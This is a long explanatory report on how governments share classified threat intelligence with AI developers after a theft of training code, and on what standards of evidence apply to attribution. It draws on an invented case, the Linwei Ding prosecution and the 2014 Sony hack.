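The United States has three levels of classification (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret), based on how much damage disclosure would do. To read a Secret report, a person needs a clearance at that level or higher. Government investigators look into the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and with rare exceptions only US citizens can hold a clearance. An applicant also needs a sponsor. CISA, describing its own programme, says people traditionally get a clearance through a job or contract with a federal agency.

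A company needs a separate site clearance to store classified documents, and the government checks who owns and controls the company before granting one. Much signals intelligence is also marked "sensitive compartmented information", and people may read it only in specially built rooms.

Even someone with the right clearance must need the information for their work, a rule known as need-to-know. Under ODNI's *ICD 710*, a directive on markings, the agency that produced a report (the originator) also decides how highly to classify it and what limits to put on passing it on. If a report is "originator controlled", an FBI agent who reads it needs the originator's permission before sharing any of it with the developer, even if the developer's security chief has a clearance. If the information came from the Dutch, they may have to agree as well.

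Britain classifies information as Official, Secret or Top Secret. Staff normally need "security check" clearance for regular access to Secret material and the more intrusive "developed vetting" for Top Secret. A company needs a site clearance to hold either. Vetting officers usually expect an applicant to have lived in Britain for several years, but don't always require British citizenship. Need-to-know and originator control apply in Britain too. The NCSC may get permission more quickly to share a secret that comes from GCHQ, its parent organisation.

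### What a cleared security chief can do

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can sponsor security clearances for people at private companies. According to DHS's *Private Sector Clearance Program for Critical Infrastructure*, a federal official nominates each person for a Secret clearance. Under a related scheme in the federal regulations (eCFR), the government shares classified cybersecurity information with employees of companies that own or operate critical infrastructure, such as banks and power plants.

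The government doesn't list AI as a critical infrastructure sector, but a developer might qualify through the information technology sector. The Secretary of Homeland Security can also open the clearance application process to others, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §662*. The department's inspector general, its internal auditor, counted only 1,991 active clearances in 2024, up from 1,819 the year before, in DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), though CISA officials considered that enough.

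Suppose the FBI invites the invented developer's security chief to its field office three weeks after the theft to read a two-page classified report. She leaves her phone in a locker and reads the report in a secure room. She learns that a second server, in Prague, belongs to a foreign intelligence service. She can't take the report with her, and she can discuss it only with people who have a clearance and a need to know.

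Back at work, she asks the network engineers to block the Prague address. They find that it belongs to a cloud provider from which a research team downloads data every night, and ask why they should interrupt the team's work. She can't tell them. They might block the address as a favour, but if they knew the reason, they would also search months of old logs for the address, examine every account that had contacted it and look for similar servers at the same provider. Even a search can spread the secret, because anyone who sees the query learns that the address matters.

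Her bigger problem is persuading the board to move the training code to an isolated network, which would cost several million dollars and slow down research. When the directors ask what has changed since last month, she can say only that she is more worried. The company's lawyers can't cite the report in court, and the security firm can't add the Prague server to its activity cluster.

She can avoid some of this by asking, before she leaves the room, what she may do with the information. The agency might let her tell the engineers to block the address as long as she doesn't explain why. British officials call this kind of permission "action on". The agency might also point her to a public report that the engineers could read and that lists the Prague server for some other reason.

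An agency in a hurry can give people temporary access for a single briefing, often called a read-in. Reuters reported in May 2013 that the FBI had done this for scores of bank executives after months of attacks on American banks' websites. The executives went to more than 40 field offices for a classified video conference about who was responsible. The public attribution came in March 2016, when prosecutors announced charges against seven Iranians. A company can therefore learn from a read-in who the sponsor is years before any public attribution. But executives lose access when the meeting ends and must still keep what they heard secret, so one who thinks of a question the next day may have no way to ask it.

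One American programme, Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, protected companies without showing them the intelligence. The government gave classified indicators to a few approved service providers, which used them to filter their customers' traffic. CISA shared 2,315 classified indicators and defensive measures this way in 2023, then closed the service that December and shared none in 2024. DHS OIG reported that CISA had decided classified indicators cost more in technology and staff than their results justified. So secret lists of addresses may not be much better than public ones for blocking attacks. But such lists are a poor guide to the value of secret intelligence for attribution, where one intercepted conversation can matter more than thousands of addresses.

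### Tearlines

An agency can also write a less secret version of a report, called a tearline. The name comes from paper reports, from which a reader could tear off the part that was safe to pass on. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (Intelligence Community Directive 209, September 2012) sets the rules for American agencies.

Suppose the full report describes a phone call in which one foreign intelligence officer told another that his team had copied the developer's files through the Rotterdam server. The tearline might read, "State-sponsored hackers have used this server to steal from American AI companies." If the agency has released the tearline as unclassified, the engineers can act on it and the security chief can show it to the board. Tearlines can still be classified, because the directive requires a lower classification only "when possible". It also requires the facts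 and judgements in a tearline to be consistent with the full report.

However, the developer can't check the evidence behind the sentence. That evidence might be the file-moving program that the developer gave to the FBI. If so, the developer would be counting its own evidence twice, and might wrongly raise its confidence that group A was behind the intrusion from 75% towards the 98% that the payment record justified.

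The directive has no procedure for a company to request a tearline. The request to the originator has to come from an intelligence agency, and the FBI counts as one. The originator should normally answer within seven days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to Americans or to the country's critical infrastructure. The seven-day limit would probably apply to the theft of files three weeks ago. The FBI can propose wording that suits the developer, but the originator has to approve it. If the originator refuses, it must give a reason, and the FBI can appeal to the head of the originating agency and finally to the Director of National Intelligence.

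The directive also lets agencies leave out certain categories of information, including counterintelligence, sensitive compartmented information and anything an allied government supplied under restrictions. Much of what an agency knows about a foreign service's attack on an AI developer could fall into one of these. The rule is stricter for raw threat reports, which analysts have not yet evaluated. If such a report identifies a specific American target, the agency must issue an unclassified tearline and rate the source as "potentially credible" or "undetermined". So if an intercepted message named the developer as the next target, an unclassified warning ought to exist, though someone would still have to deliver it to the developer.

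### When an agency has to warn the target

American intelligence agencies have a duty to warn people of some threats. According to FAS's *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015), Intelligence Community Directive 191 applies when an agency has credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping. It covers foreigners as well as Americans, and threats to a place of business as well as to a named person. An agency that knew a gang planned to kidnap an engineer to get at the model weights would normally have to warn someone, but the directive would not apply if the gang planned to copy the weights over the internet.

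*How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?*, a post on the national security blog emptywheel, argued that the NSA had secretly interpreted "serious bodily harm" to include threats to property, so the agency would have to warn a company like Sony of a major hack. But the duty-to-warn directive defines serious bodily injury as injury that involves a substantial risk of death, or serious and permanent disfigurement or impairment. Its mention of a place of business most naturally refers to threats against the people inside. Even when lives are at risk, agencies can sometimes withhold a warning to protect their sources.

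In cases of theft, a developer depends on the FBI's policy of notifying victims. The FBI usually follows that policy willingly, but a company can do little if an agency decides that protecting a source matters more than notifying the victim.

### Advisories and colour codes

Joint advisories reach the most people. In May 2023, agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published one about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that hid in American infrastructure by using its victims' own administrative tools. It listed commands that defenders could search for in their records. Anyone can read an advisory, including a foreign engineer, a board member or a judge, but the hackers can also read it and change their methods. Agencies have to agree on the wording, so an advisory may come out months after an intrusion. It also won't describe any one victim's case.

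Agencies and companies in many countries use the Traffic Light Protocol for information that is sensitive but unclassified. The sender labels a document to show how far recipients may pass it on.

| Label | Who may see it |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
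| GREEN | The wider community of defenders, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

An AMBER warning about the Prague server would let the security chief tell the engineers everything in it. Strictly, she would need the sender's permission to give it to her outside security firm, since the firm is the developer's supplier and not its client. The labels have no legal force of their own and don't change who may read classified material. An agency that fears losing a source is therefore unlikely to rely on them, and will usually remove the most revealing details before it sends anything.

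The NCSC also brings in industry staff through its Industry 100 scheme, which vets people from companies and takes them on part-time secondment while their employers keep paying them. A secondee from an AI developer could tell analysts which stolen files would be useful to a foreign laboratory, and would learn how the NCSC judges evidence. But like the security chief, the secondee would return each week to colleagues they were not allowed to tell about what happened at the NCSC. The NCSC would also have to keep a secondee away from information about a competitor's intrusion.

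### Why AI developers are hard to brief

Many people at American AI companies could not get a clearance even with a sponsor. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. That figure overstates how many are ineligible, because it includes people who have become citizens and Americans who studied overseas. Most researchers don't need to read intelligence reports, but investigators may need their help to tell which stolen files matter or whether a Sunday login was unusual, and might have to ask without explaining why.

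Offices abroad add another obstacle. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where OpenAI and Anthropic also have offices. A British employee with developed vetting still can't read an American report unless the agency that produced it has released it to Britain. If an intruder moves from a company's San Francisco network to its London one, the staff tracking the intruder in each city may have to work from different accounts of who it is.

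Some developers already have cleared staff because they sell to governments. OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist*, a job advertisement, describes an Industrial Security team that arranges the clearances and briefings employees need for classified government work. Anthropic has offered models for classified settings since June 2025, and Google's cloud business does classified work, so both companies probably have cleared staff too, though Google's may not work at DeepMind. None of the three appears to have published how many cleared staff it has, or whether any of those staff defend the company's own network.

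An engineer who holds a clearance to install a model for the Pentagon has no automatic right to read about the Prague server, because the job doesn't require it. The clearance also depends on the contract, so if agencies end a developer's contracts under NSPM-11, the June memorandum, the developer could be left without cleared staff. The White House allows exceptions of up to a year, and sharing threat intelligence is one possible reason for an exception.

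The memorandum offers help with vetting staff, but this wouldn't entitle anyone to read secrets. An agency might check a job applicant against its files and tell the company whether it had concerns. The company would then have to decide, without seeing the evidence, whether to reject the applicant. Just Security warns that employment and privacy constraints complicate such vetting.

### How well the sharing works

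The best figures are for Automated Indicator Sharing, a free CISA service that lets computers at companies and agencies exchange unclassified indicators. In a 2024 audit, the inspector general found that the service had shrunk badly. According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*, a key federal agency had stopped contributing because of unspecified security concerns, and CISA had no strategy for recruiting participants. The inspector general's 2025 follow-up covers two more years.

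| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The recovery in 2024 is much smaller than it looks. One private cybersecurity platform, which joined that March, supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% in the federal one. Without it, the total would have been about 1.5 million. Many indicators probably appear in both collections, so the number of distinct indicators may be closer to half the total.

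Participants told CISA that they had more trouble picking out the indicators relevant to their own industry than coping with the number of indicators. Only ten of the 135 participants the auditors approached answered their questions, and those ten found the service useful.

Even a much larger service would do little for attribution. CISA removes the contributor's identity before passing on an indicator, so a developer that finds a match learns that someone else has seen the address, but not who, or what the intruder took from them. Analysts need that context to build an activity cluster. CISA told the inspector general that it had no near-term plans to end the service, which costs about $1 million a month, and that it would finish weighing the costs and benefits by 30 June 2026.

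Inspectors general also report jointly to Congress on the sharing of threat information. Mondaq's *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works But Barriers Remain* describes one of these reports, which found the sharing adequate. The reviews must assess whether agencies classify indicators properly, but this is a weak test of over-classification, which means keeping information more secret than it needs to be. For the Homeland Security part, auditors sampled 30 classified indicators from 2023 and found all the labels correct. CISA had copied those labels from the original sources, so the check could not show whether the sources should have been secret. CISA officials also reported no difficulties with classification in the automated service, as expected, because it doesn't carry classified information.

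### Should agencies declassify more?

Some of the criticism comes from inside the intelligence agencies. In January 2022 Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, wrote to two senators that flaws in the classification system were harming national security by making it harder to share information in time. ODNI's own directive on markings already calls for the lowest appropriate classification. An indicator loses value quickly. Once group A abandons the Rotterdam server, its address can no longer help anyone block an attack, though a victim could still find it in old logs. If a security firm has already published the address, an agency protects very little by keeping its own copy secret.

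The agencies reply that a fact that looks harmless on its own can still expose a source. A hacking group can compare several releases and trace them to a common origin, such as a single compromised phone. A lost source may take years to replace, and until then the agency can't give the warnings that depended on it. Allies may also share less intelligence, as the Dutch reportedly did.

Outsiders can't tell how often agencies lose a source because of a disclosure, since agencies rarely admit when this has happened. The officials who decide whether to share intelligence also have reason to be too cautious. They may be blamed if a source is lost, but probably not for an intrusion that a withheld report could have prevented.

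The case for wider release is strongest for indicators that an agency could plausibly have obtained in several ways. For example, a server address seen at ten victims reveals little about how the agency learned of it. The case is weakest for evidence that identifies a sponsor, because that evidence often comes from one person or one intercepted line, which release could expose. Wider declassification would therefore help developers detect intruders more than identify their sponsors.

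### The planned AI sharing centre

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, which collects and shares its members' threat reports. In July 2025 President Trump's AI Action Plan called for an ISAC for AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director.

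In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said the plan was still a "pre-decisional memo" with several options and no timetable (Nextgov/FCW, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). The center does not appear to have launched since. In July the White House announced a group of AI developers and providers of essential services, as the June order required, but the group deals with software vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

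Existing organisations doubt that a new center is necessary. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own center, argued for using the current ones in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a congressional subcommittee that building on trusted relationships would be faster than creating new institutions. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded body whose six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) already have an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Both organisations have an interest in keeping their roles, but Meserole's point about speed looks stronger now that more than a year has passed without the new center launching.

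Neither a new center nor the Forum could pass classified reports to uncleared members. But federal law lets representatives of information-sharing organisations apply for clearances. A few cleared analysts could therefore read reports on behalf of every developer, ask agencies for tearlines that the developers could use, and notice when two members had encountered the same intruder. This would be cheaper than clearing staff at each company, though the originator would still have to approve every sentence passed on to developers.

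Another proposal is to make AI a critical infrastructure sector. The non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation called for this in August 2026, with CISA as the lead agency. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that designation can bring free help with incidents and threat intelligence tailored to the industry. It would also settle whether developers qualify for the clearance programmes. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expects agencies to fight over which of them would lead. CISA's position has not obviously improved since. In November, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was missing from public discussions of the administration's new AI task force.

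The legal protection for companies that share threat information is also temporary. It comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire in September 2025. Congress has since passed short extensions, including one to January 2026 (FDD, 2026). The current extension lasts until 11 December 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want the law extended to 2035. If the law lapses, a developer could still send the FBI the Rotterdam address, but its lawyers would probably want to review the message first.

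## How strong must the evidence be before someone is blamed?

Once the developer, the FBI and the intelligence agencies have shared what evidence they can, whether it is enough to blame a group depends on what they want to do next. An analyst may rightly tell a minister that the group was probably responsible, even if a jury should acquit on the same evidence.

In the invented case, investigators put the probability that A carried out the theft at 75% when they had only the file-moving program, and at 98% once they also had the payment record. The table compares both figures with the standards of intelligence assessment, criminal law (which has one threshold for charging and another for convicting), international law and private security firms. In the last column, the payment record comes from a spy at the hosting company instead of the Dutch police, so it is classified.

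| Standard | What the accuser must show | Tool alone (75%) | Tool and payment record (98%) | The same, with the record classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence assessment | No fixed minimum, but analysts must state how probable the judgement is | "Likely" | "Almost certain" | No change for readers with clearance |
| US indictment | Probable cause | Enough, if there is a person to charge | Enough, on the same condition | Probably back to the tool alone |
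| Criminal conviction | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt | Fails | May pass | Fails |
| International law | That the state carried out, ordered or controlled the theft | Fails | Fails without evidence about the sponsor | The accusing state can rely on it, but a court could not |
| Private firms | Whatever the firm's own rules require | Supports a link to a cluster | May support high confidence | The firm never sees it |

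### What intelligence analysts mean by "likely"

American analysts have to follow ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, 2015), which ties certain words to percentages. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives a similar scale, called the probability yardstick.

| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
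| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

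The scales are meant to ensure that readers understand a word as the analyst intended it. British analysts use words instead of numbers because most intelligence judgements aren't based on quantitative data, and a figure would look more precise than it is.

The American and British scales differ most in the middle. In the earlier calculation, where A was assumed to be easy to imitate, the tool gave a 49% probability to A and 41% to an imitator. An American analyst would call the imitator "unlikely", while a British one would call it a "realistic possibility". A reader could easily take these as conflicting advice.

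Analysts rate their confidence separately from the probability. In the UK government's scheme, confidence reflects how sound and stable the basis for the probability is. Analysts need this rating in the payment record example because the 98% holds only if the record and the tool are independent evidence. Otherwise, the probability could fall to 88% or even 83%. An analyst who couldn't check whether they were independent might write that A was almost certainly responsible, then add in a separate sentence that confidence in this judgement was only moderate. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers may confuse them.

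Governments often publish either a probability or a confidence level, but not both. In April 2021 the White House said that US intelligence had "high confidence" that Russia's SVR was behind the SolarWinds intrusion, while Britain's NCSC judged it "highly likely". The British phrase implies a probability of 80–90%, but the American one gives no probability, so outsiders can't tell whether the two governments thought it equally probable.

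An ODNI paper from 2018, *A Guide to Cyber Attribution*, blurs the distinction further. It tells analysts to look at an intruder's habits, infrastructure, malware and intent, and at reports from outside sources, and then defines the confidence levels partly in the language of the courts:

- High confidence means that the evidence is beyond reasonable doubt and there is no reasonable alternative.
- Moderate confidence means that the evidence is clear and convincing, with only a circumstantial case for any alternative.
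- Low confidence means that more than half of the evidence points one way, but there are significant gaps.

On this scale, the tool alone would justify low confidence. If the analyst also had the payment record, the rating would depend on whether they still considered an imitator a reasonable alternative. These definitions combine how probable the conclusion is with how good the evidence is, which Directive 203 is meant to keep separate. They also use a standard from criminal trials, but no defence lawyer tests whether the evidence meets it.

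A confidence level is little use unless the analyst explains it. Research from the National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which proved badly wrong, among the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of whether intelligence reports express uncertainty properly. An intelligence community directive now requires analysts to identify gaps in their information, consider plausible alternatives and, where appropriate, name evidence that would change their view. A company that receives only a tearline, the version of a report written for wider release, may see none of this, but it can ask for it. The directive does not cover purely law enforcement information, so an FBI case file need not use the same terms.

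### Charging and convicting

To bring a serious federal charge in the United States, prosecutors normally have to persuade a grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens that there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the accused committed the crime. At least twelve jurors must agree. The jurors usually hear only the prosecution's side and can rely on second-hand evidence that a trial judge would exclude. The Supreme Court hasn't defined probable cause as a percentage, but has said that it doesn't require guilt to be more likely than not.

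Prosecutors have to charge a person or an organisation, and the 75% figure applies to group A. It would be enough if it applied to a person, but prosecutors would need to identify a member of the group and show what that member did.

Justice Department policy is stricter than the law. Prosecutors are supposed to bring a charge only if they expect to have enough admissible evidence to convict. But when the accused is an officer in a foreign capital, there will probably never be a trial to test that expectation. Keitner's *Attribution by Indictment* counts more than a dozen US indictments since 2014 that implicated China, Iran, Russia or North Korea in malicious cyber activity, ten of them in 2018 alone. These indictments can be very detailed, but without a trial they give only the prosecution's account.

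England and Wales have no grand jury. The Crown Prosecution Service normally charges a suspect only if it thinks a court is more likely than not to convict. It would probably not charge anyone if the tool were the only evidence, because a jury should acquit.

To convict, a jury in either country has to be sure of guilt, or satisfied beyond reasonable doubt. Courts avoid giving a percentage, though American judges who answered surveys have put the standard at around 90% on average. A 75% probability that A did it leaves a one-in-four chance that somebody else did, which is plainly a reasonable doubt. At 98%, the case may succeed, but the defence would press hard on whether an imitator could have used the payment account. A civil court requires only a probability above 50%, so a developer suing a rival company could win on weaker evidence.

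If the payment record is classified, the jury may never see it. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, an American judge can let prosecutors use a summary if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to mount a defence. Prosecutors can't show a jury evidence that they hide from the accused. If the agency refuses to release even a usable summary, the jury has only the tool and the 75%. The judge may also dismiss the charge if the defence needs the secret material. British law is stricter about intercepted communications, which the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 generally bars from court.

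Agencies can sometimes avoid revealing secret intelligence in court by using it only as a lead. For example, a spy's tip might tell the FBI which records to request from a Dutch hosting company, and the Dutch police can then obtain them openly. Defence lawyers object when prosecutors conceal the tip, since they can't challenge how an investigation began if they don't know what prompted it. The method also works only if the hosting company still has the records.

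### Linwei Ding and the link to China

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, shows how much a court can demand even when it is clear who took the files. Ding was an insider, so investigators did not have to trace a rented server or rule out an imitator. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, he copied internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, totaling an estimated 14,000 pages. The trade secrets among them described the chips and software Google uses to train and run large AI models.

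A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024. A new indictment in February 2025 divided the trade secrets into seven categories and charged him with both theft of trade secrets and economic espionage for each category. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* gives the maximum penalties as 10 years and $250,000 for each count of theft, and 15 years and $5 million for each count of espionage.

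On the espionage counts, prosecutors had to prove that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body under its control. They did not have to prove that any government had asked for it. Ding's lawyers argued before the trial that the law required a government sponsor, but Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument, Courthouse News reported.

The evidence of intent came from Ding's plans for his own AI company in China. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he would help China's computing infrastructure reach "the international level". Prosecutors also said he meant to help two state-controlled bodies with a supercomputer and custom chips. Ding's lawyer told the jury he had never used, transferred or tried to sell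 the documents. The jury deliberated for three hours on 29 January 2026 and convicted him on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

On 20 August, Chhabria acquitted Ding of the seven espionage counts and upheld the seven for theft. One difficulty was that Ding had uploaded the files between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with state bodies came mainly from September 2023 onwards. At a hearing before the ruling, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in the autumn. Ding had also downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, but Chhabria did not think prosecutors had told the jury that this was a theft in itself.

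Ding's lawyer said prosecutors could have solved this with a few sentences at the trial. That probably would not have been enough, because Chhabria also found the later evidence weak. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the ruling said there was no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, and that the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

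Prosecutors failed to prove the intent needed to convict Ding, a former Google engineer, of espionage. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* concluded that the government "proved a theft and did not prove a state", but the espionage charges didn't require proof that a state was involved in the theft. An outside hacker's intent would usually be harder to prove, since the hacker is less likely to leave behind investor presentations and job applications, as Ding did.

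On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The result may change, because the Justice Department is appealing against the espionage acquittals and, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, Ding is appealing against his conviction.

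The government could also act without a jury. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, on MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had invested in it, and on three firms linked to MiraclePlus. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes the department's finding that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of trade secrets. That finding does not require a link to the Chinese state, so it doesn't contradict Chhabria's ruling. Under the U.S. sanctions law, the president must choose at least five measures against a company named in the required report, and these can include blocking its property in the United States.

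American prosecutors have proved a state link when they had better evidence. Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, in 2018 and extradited him to the United States, where a jury convicted him in 2021 of conspiring and attempting to steal aviation technology. Xu worked for the state, so prosecutors did not have to infer a connection from a business plan. Charging a state-owned company directly can fail for a different reason. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes how China's Pangang Group companies spent years disputing whether prosecutors had validly delivered a summons. The Justice Department dropped that case in July 2026 and can't bring it again.

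### When a hacker's acts count as a state's

Under international law, a state's responsibility for a hack depends on its relationship with the hackers. The acts of a state's army or intelligence service count as the state's, even if the officers exceed their orders. If group A is a unit of such a service, evidence that identifies A also identifies the state. If A is a contractor or a gang, the usual test is whether it carried out the theft on the state's instructions or under the state's direction or control.

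The International Court of Justice interpreted control narrowly in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government, and had helped them choose targets. The court held the United States responsible for its own actions, including its support for the rebels, but not for the contras' abuses. Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which those abuses took place.

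The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding study by a group of international lawyers, applies this test to hacking. A state is responsible for a group's operation only if it instructed the group to carry it out, or directed or controlled it. Giving the group money or malware does not make the state responsible for everything the group does with them. Critics think this makes it too easy for governments to use hackers they can disown. A UN war crimes tribunal adopted a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups in 1999, but the International Court of Justice declined to follow it in 2007.

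The 98% in the invented case is only the probability that A carried out the theft. Suppose investigators are 80% sure that, if A did it, a foreign ministry gave the order. The probability that the ministry ordered A to carry out the theft is then 0.98 × 0.80, or 78%. Before the payment record, it was 0.75 × 0.80, or 60%. Even complete certainty about A would raise it only to 80%, so at this point investigators would gain more from one good source in the ministry than from another month studying the server logs. If A stole the code first and sold it to the ministry later, the state would probably not be responsible for the theft. A state can become responsible by openly adopting an act as its own, but quietly buying the code is unlikely to qualify.

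International law has no agreed percentage for how certain an accuser must be. For the gravest charges, such as genocide, the International Court of Justice has required evidence that is "fully conclusive". In 2003 it called American evidence that Iran had laid a mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and did not accept it as proof. Most accusations of hacking never reach a court, so the accusing state judges its own evidence and can rely on secret intelligence. The *Tallinn Manual* says the state should be as certain as a reasonable state would be in the same position. If it retaliates against the wrong country in a way that would normally be unlawful, it may break the law itself.

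In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Herbert Lin argues that deciding which party is ultimately responsible raises legal, policy and political questions as well as factual ones. International law has no general ban on espionage, so a government could prove that a foreign ministry ordered the theft of training code and still have difficulty naming the rule the ministry broke.

### What private firms require of themselves

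Security firms set their own standards, limited only by the risk of a defamation suit, and many borrow from the intelligence agencies. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* adapts ODNI's scale. Sophos' researchers generally reserve "high confidence" for sound arguments based on consistent, high-quality reports from several sources, with few gaps. The file-moving program alone would not meet that standard. It also would not be enough for Unit 42 to give the group a permanent name or for TrendAI to raise its confidence.

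The payment record might satisfy all three firms, but they usually can't see it. A firm can therefore reach "high confidence" by its own rules with much less information than an agency using the same words. An agency can also reach it with less information than a firm, if the intruder attacked clients of the firm that the agency doesn't know about.

DomainTools' *Conceptualizing a Continuum of Cyber Threat Attribution* proposes that private analysts stop treating attribution as all-or-nothing, because different statements are useful to different people. The invented developer's engineers, for example, can search for A's tools without knowing which country A works for. The proposal is sensible for a firm whose only evidence is the tool, since it can defend a claim such as "the same group that attacked two chip designers". But a board deciding whether to spend millions on isolating its network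 may need to know who the sponsor is, and a better description of the cluster won't identify the sponsor.

### Must a government publish its evidence?

In May 2018 Jeremy Wright, then the UK Attorney General, said in a speech that international law does not oblige a state to disclose the information behind an attribution. The State Department's legal adviser had taken the same view in 2016, and the *Tallinn Manual* lawyers found too little support among states to establish such a duty. *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* points out that the US government's October 2016 statement blaming Russia for the DNC hack offered no evidence. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* found that only some official attributions mention evidence or probability, but that references to evidence had since increased slightly.

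UN groups of government experts agreed in 2015 and again in 2021 that accusations of wrongful acts by states "should be substantiated". This is a recommendation, and the groups did not specify who should receive the evidence. A government could reasonably claim to have followed it by privately briefing its allies or the accused state.

In *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020), the American law professor Kristen Eichensehr argues that states should make international law require public attributions to include enough evidence for others to cross-check them. She does not ask governments to release all their evidence. Security firms, academics and other states could compare the published traces with their own records, which would expose some mistakes and make correct accusations more persuasive. Publishing evidence would also give a wrongly accused state specific claims to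 rebut.

Governments object to this for the same reason they resist wider declassification. If accusing someone means losing a source, they may prefer to say nothing, and the public would then learn less than it does now. Partial disclosure is also a problem, because an agency will most readily release the evidence it least minds losing, such as malware samples and server addresses, and these are among the easier traces to fake. The public case may therefore look much weaker than the real one.

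### Sony Pictures, 2014

On 24 November 2014, hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace disabled computers at Sony Pictures. They published stolen emails and unreleased films, and later threatened cinemas that planned to show *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader. On 19 December the FBI blamed the North Korean government. It cited code similar to earlier North Korean malware, overlapping internet addresses and similarities to a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters. It said it could not share all its evidence without endangering sources and methods.

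Several security experts, including Bruce Schneier, had good reason to doubt the FBI's claim that North Korea had hacked Sony, because an imitator could have reused the code and servers the FBI cited as evidence. The security firm Norse suggested that a former Sony employee was involved, a theory the FBI rejected. In January 2015 James Comey, then the FBI's director, added that the hackers had sometimes failed to hide their connections and had used IP addresses that only North Koreans used. This evidence would be harder to fake, but outsiders could not check it.

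On 18 January the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had begun breaking into North Korean networks in 2010, and that evidence from this access had helped convince President Obama that North Korea was responsible. If so, the doubters had been judging the case by its weakest evidence. But the newspaper relied largely on unnamed officials, who had an interest in defending the accusation, so readers still had to take the evidence on trust.

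The public case became much stronger in September 2018, when prosecutors unsealed a complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. In an affidavit, the FBI traced email and social media accounts that linked the Sony attack to other operations, including the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. Investigators had used about 100 search warrants, covering roughly 1,000 accounts. The complaint only had to show probable cause, and no court has tried Park. Even so, security firms could compare many of the details with their own records.

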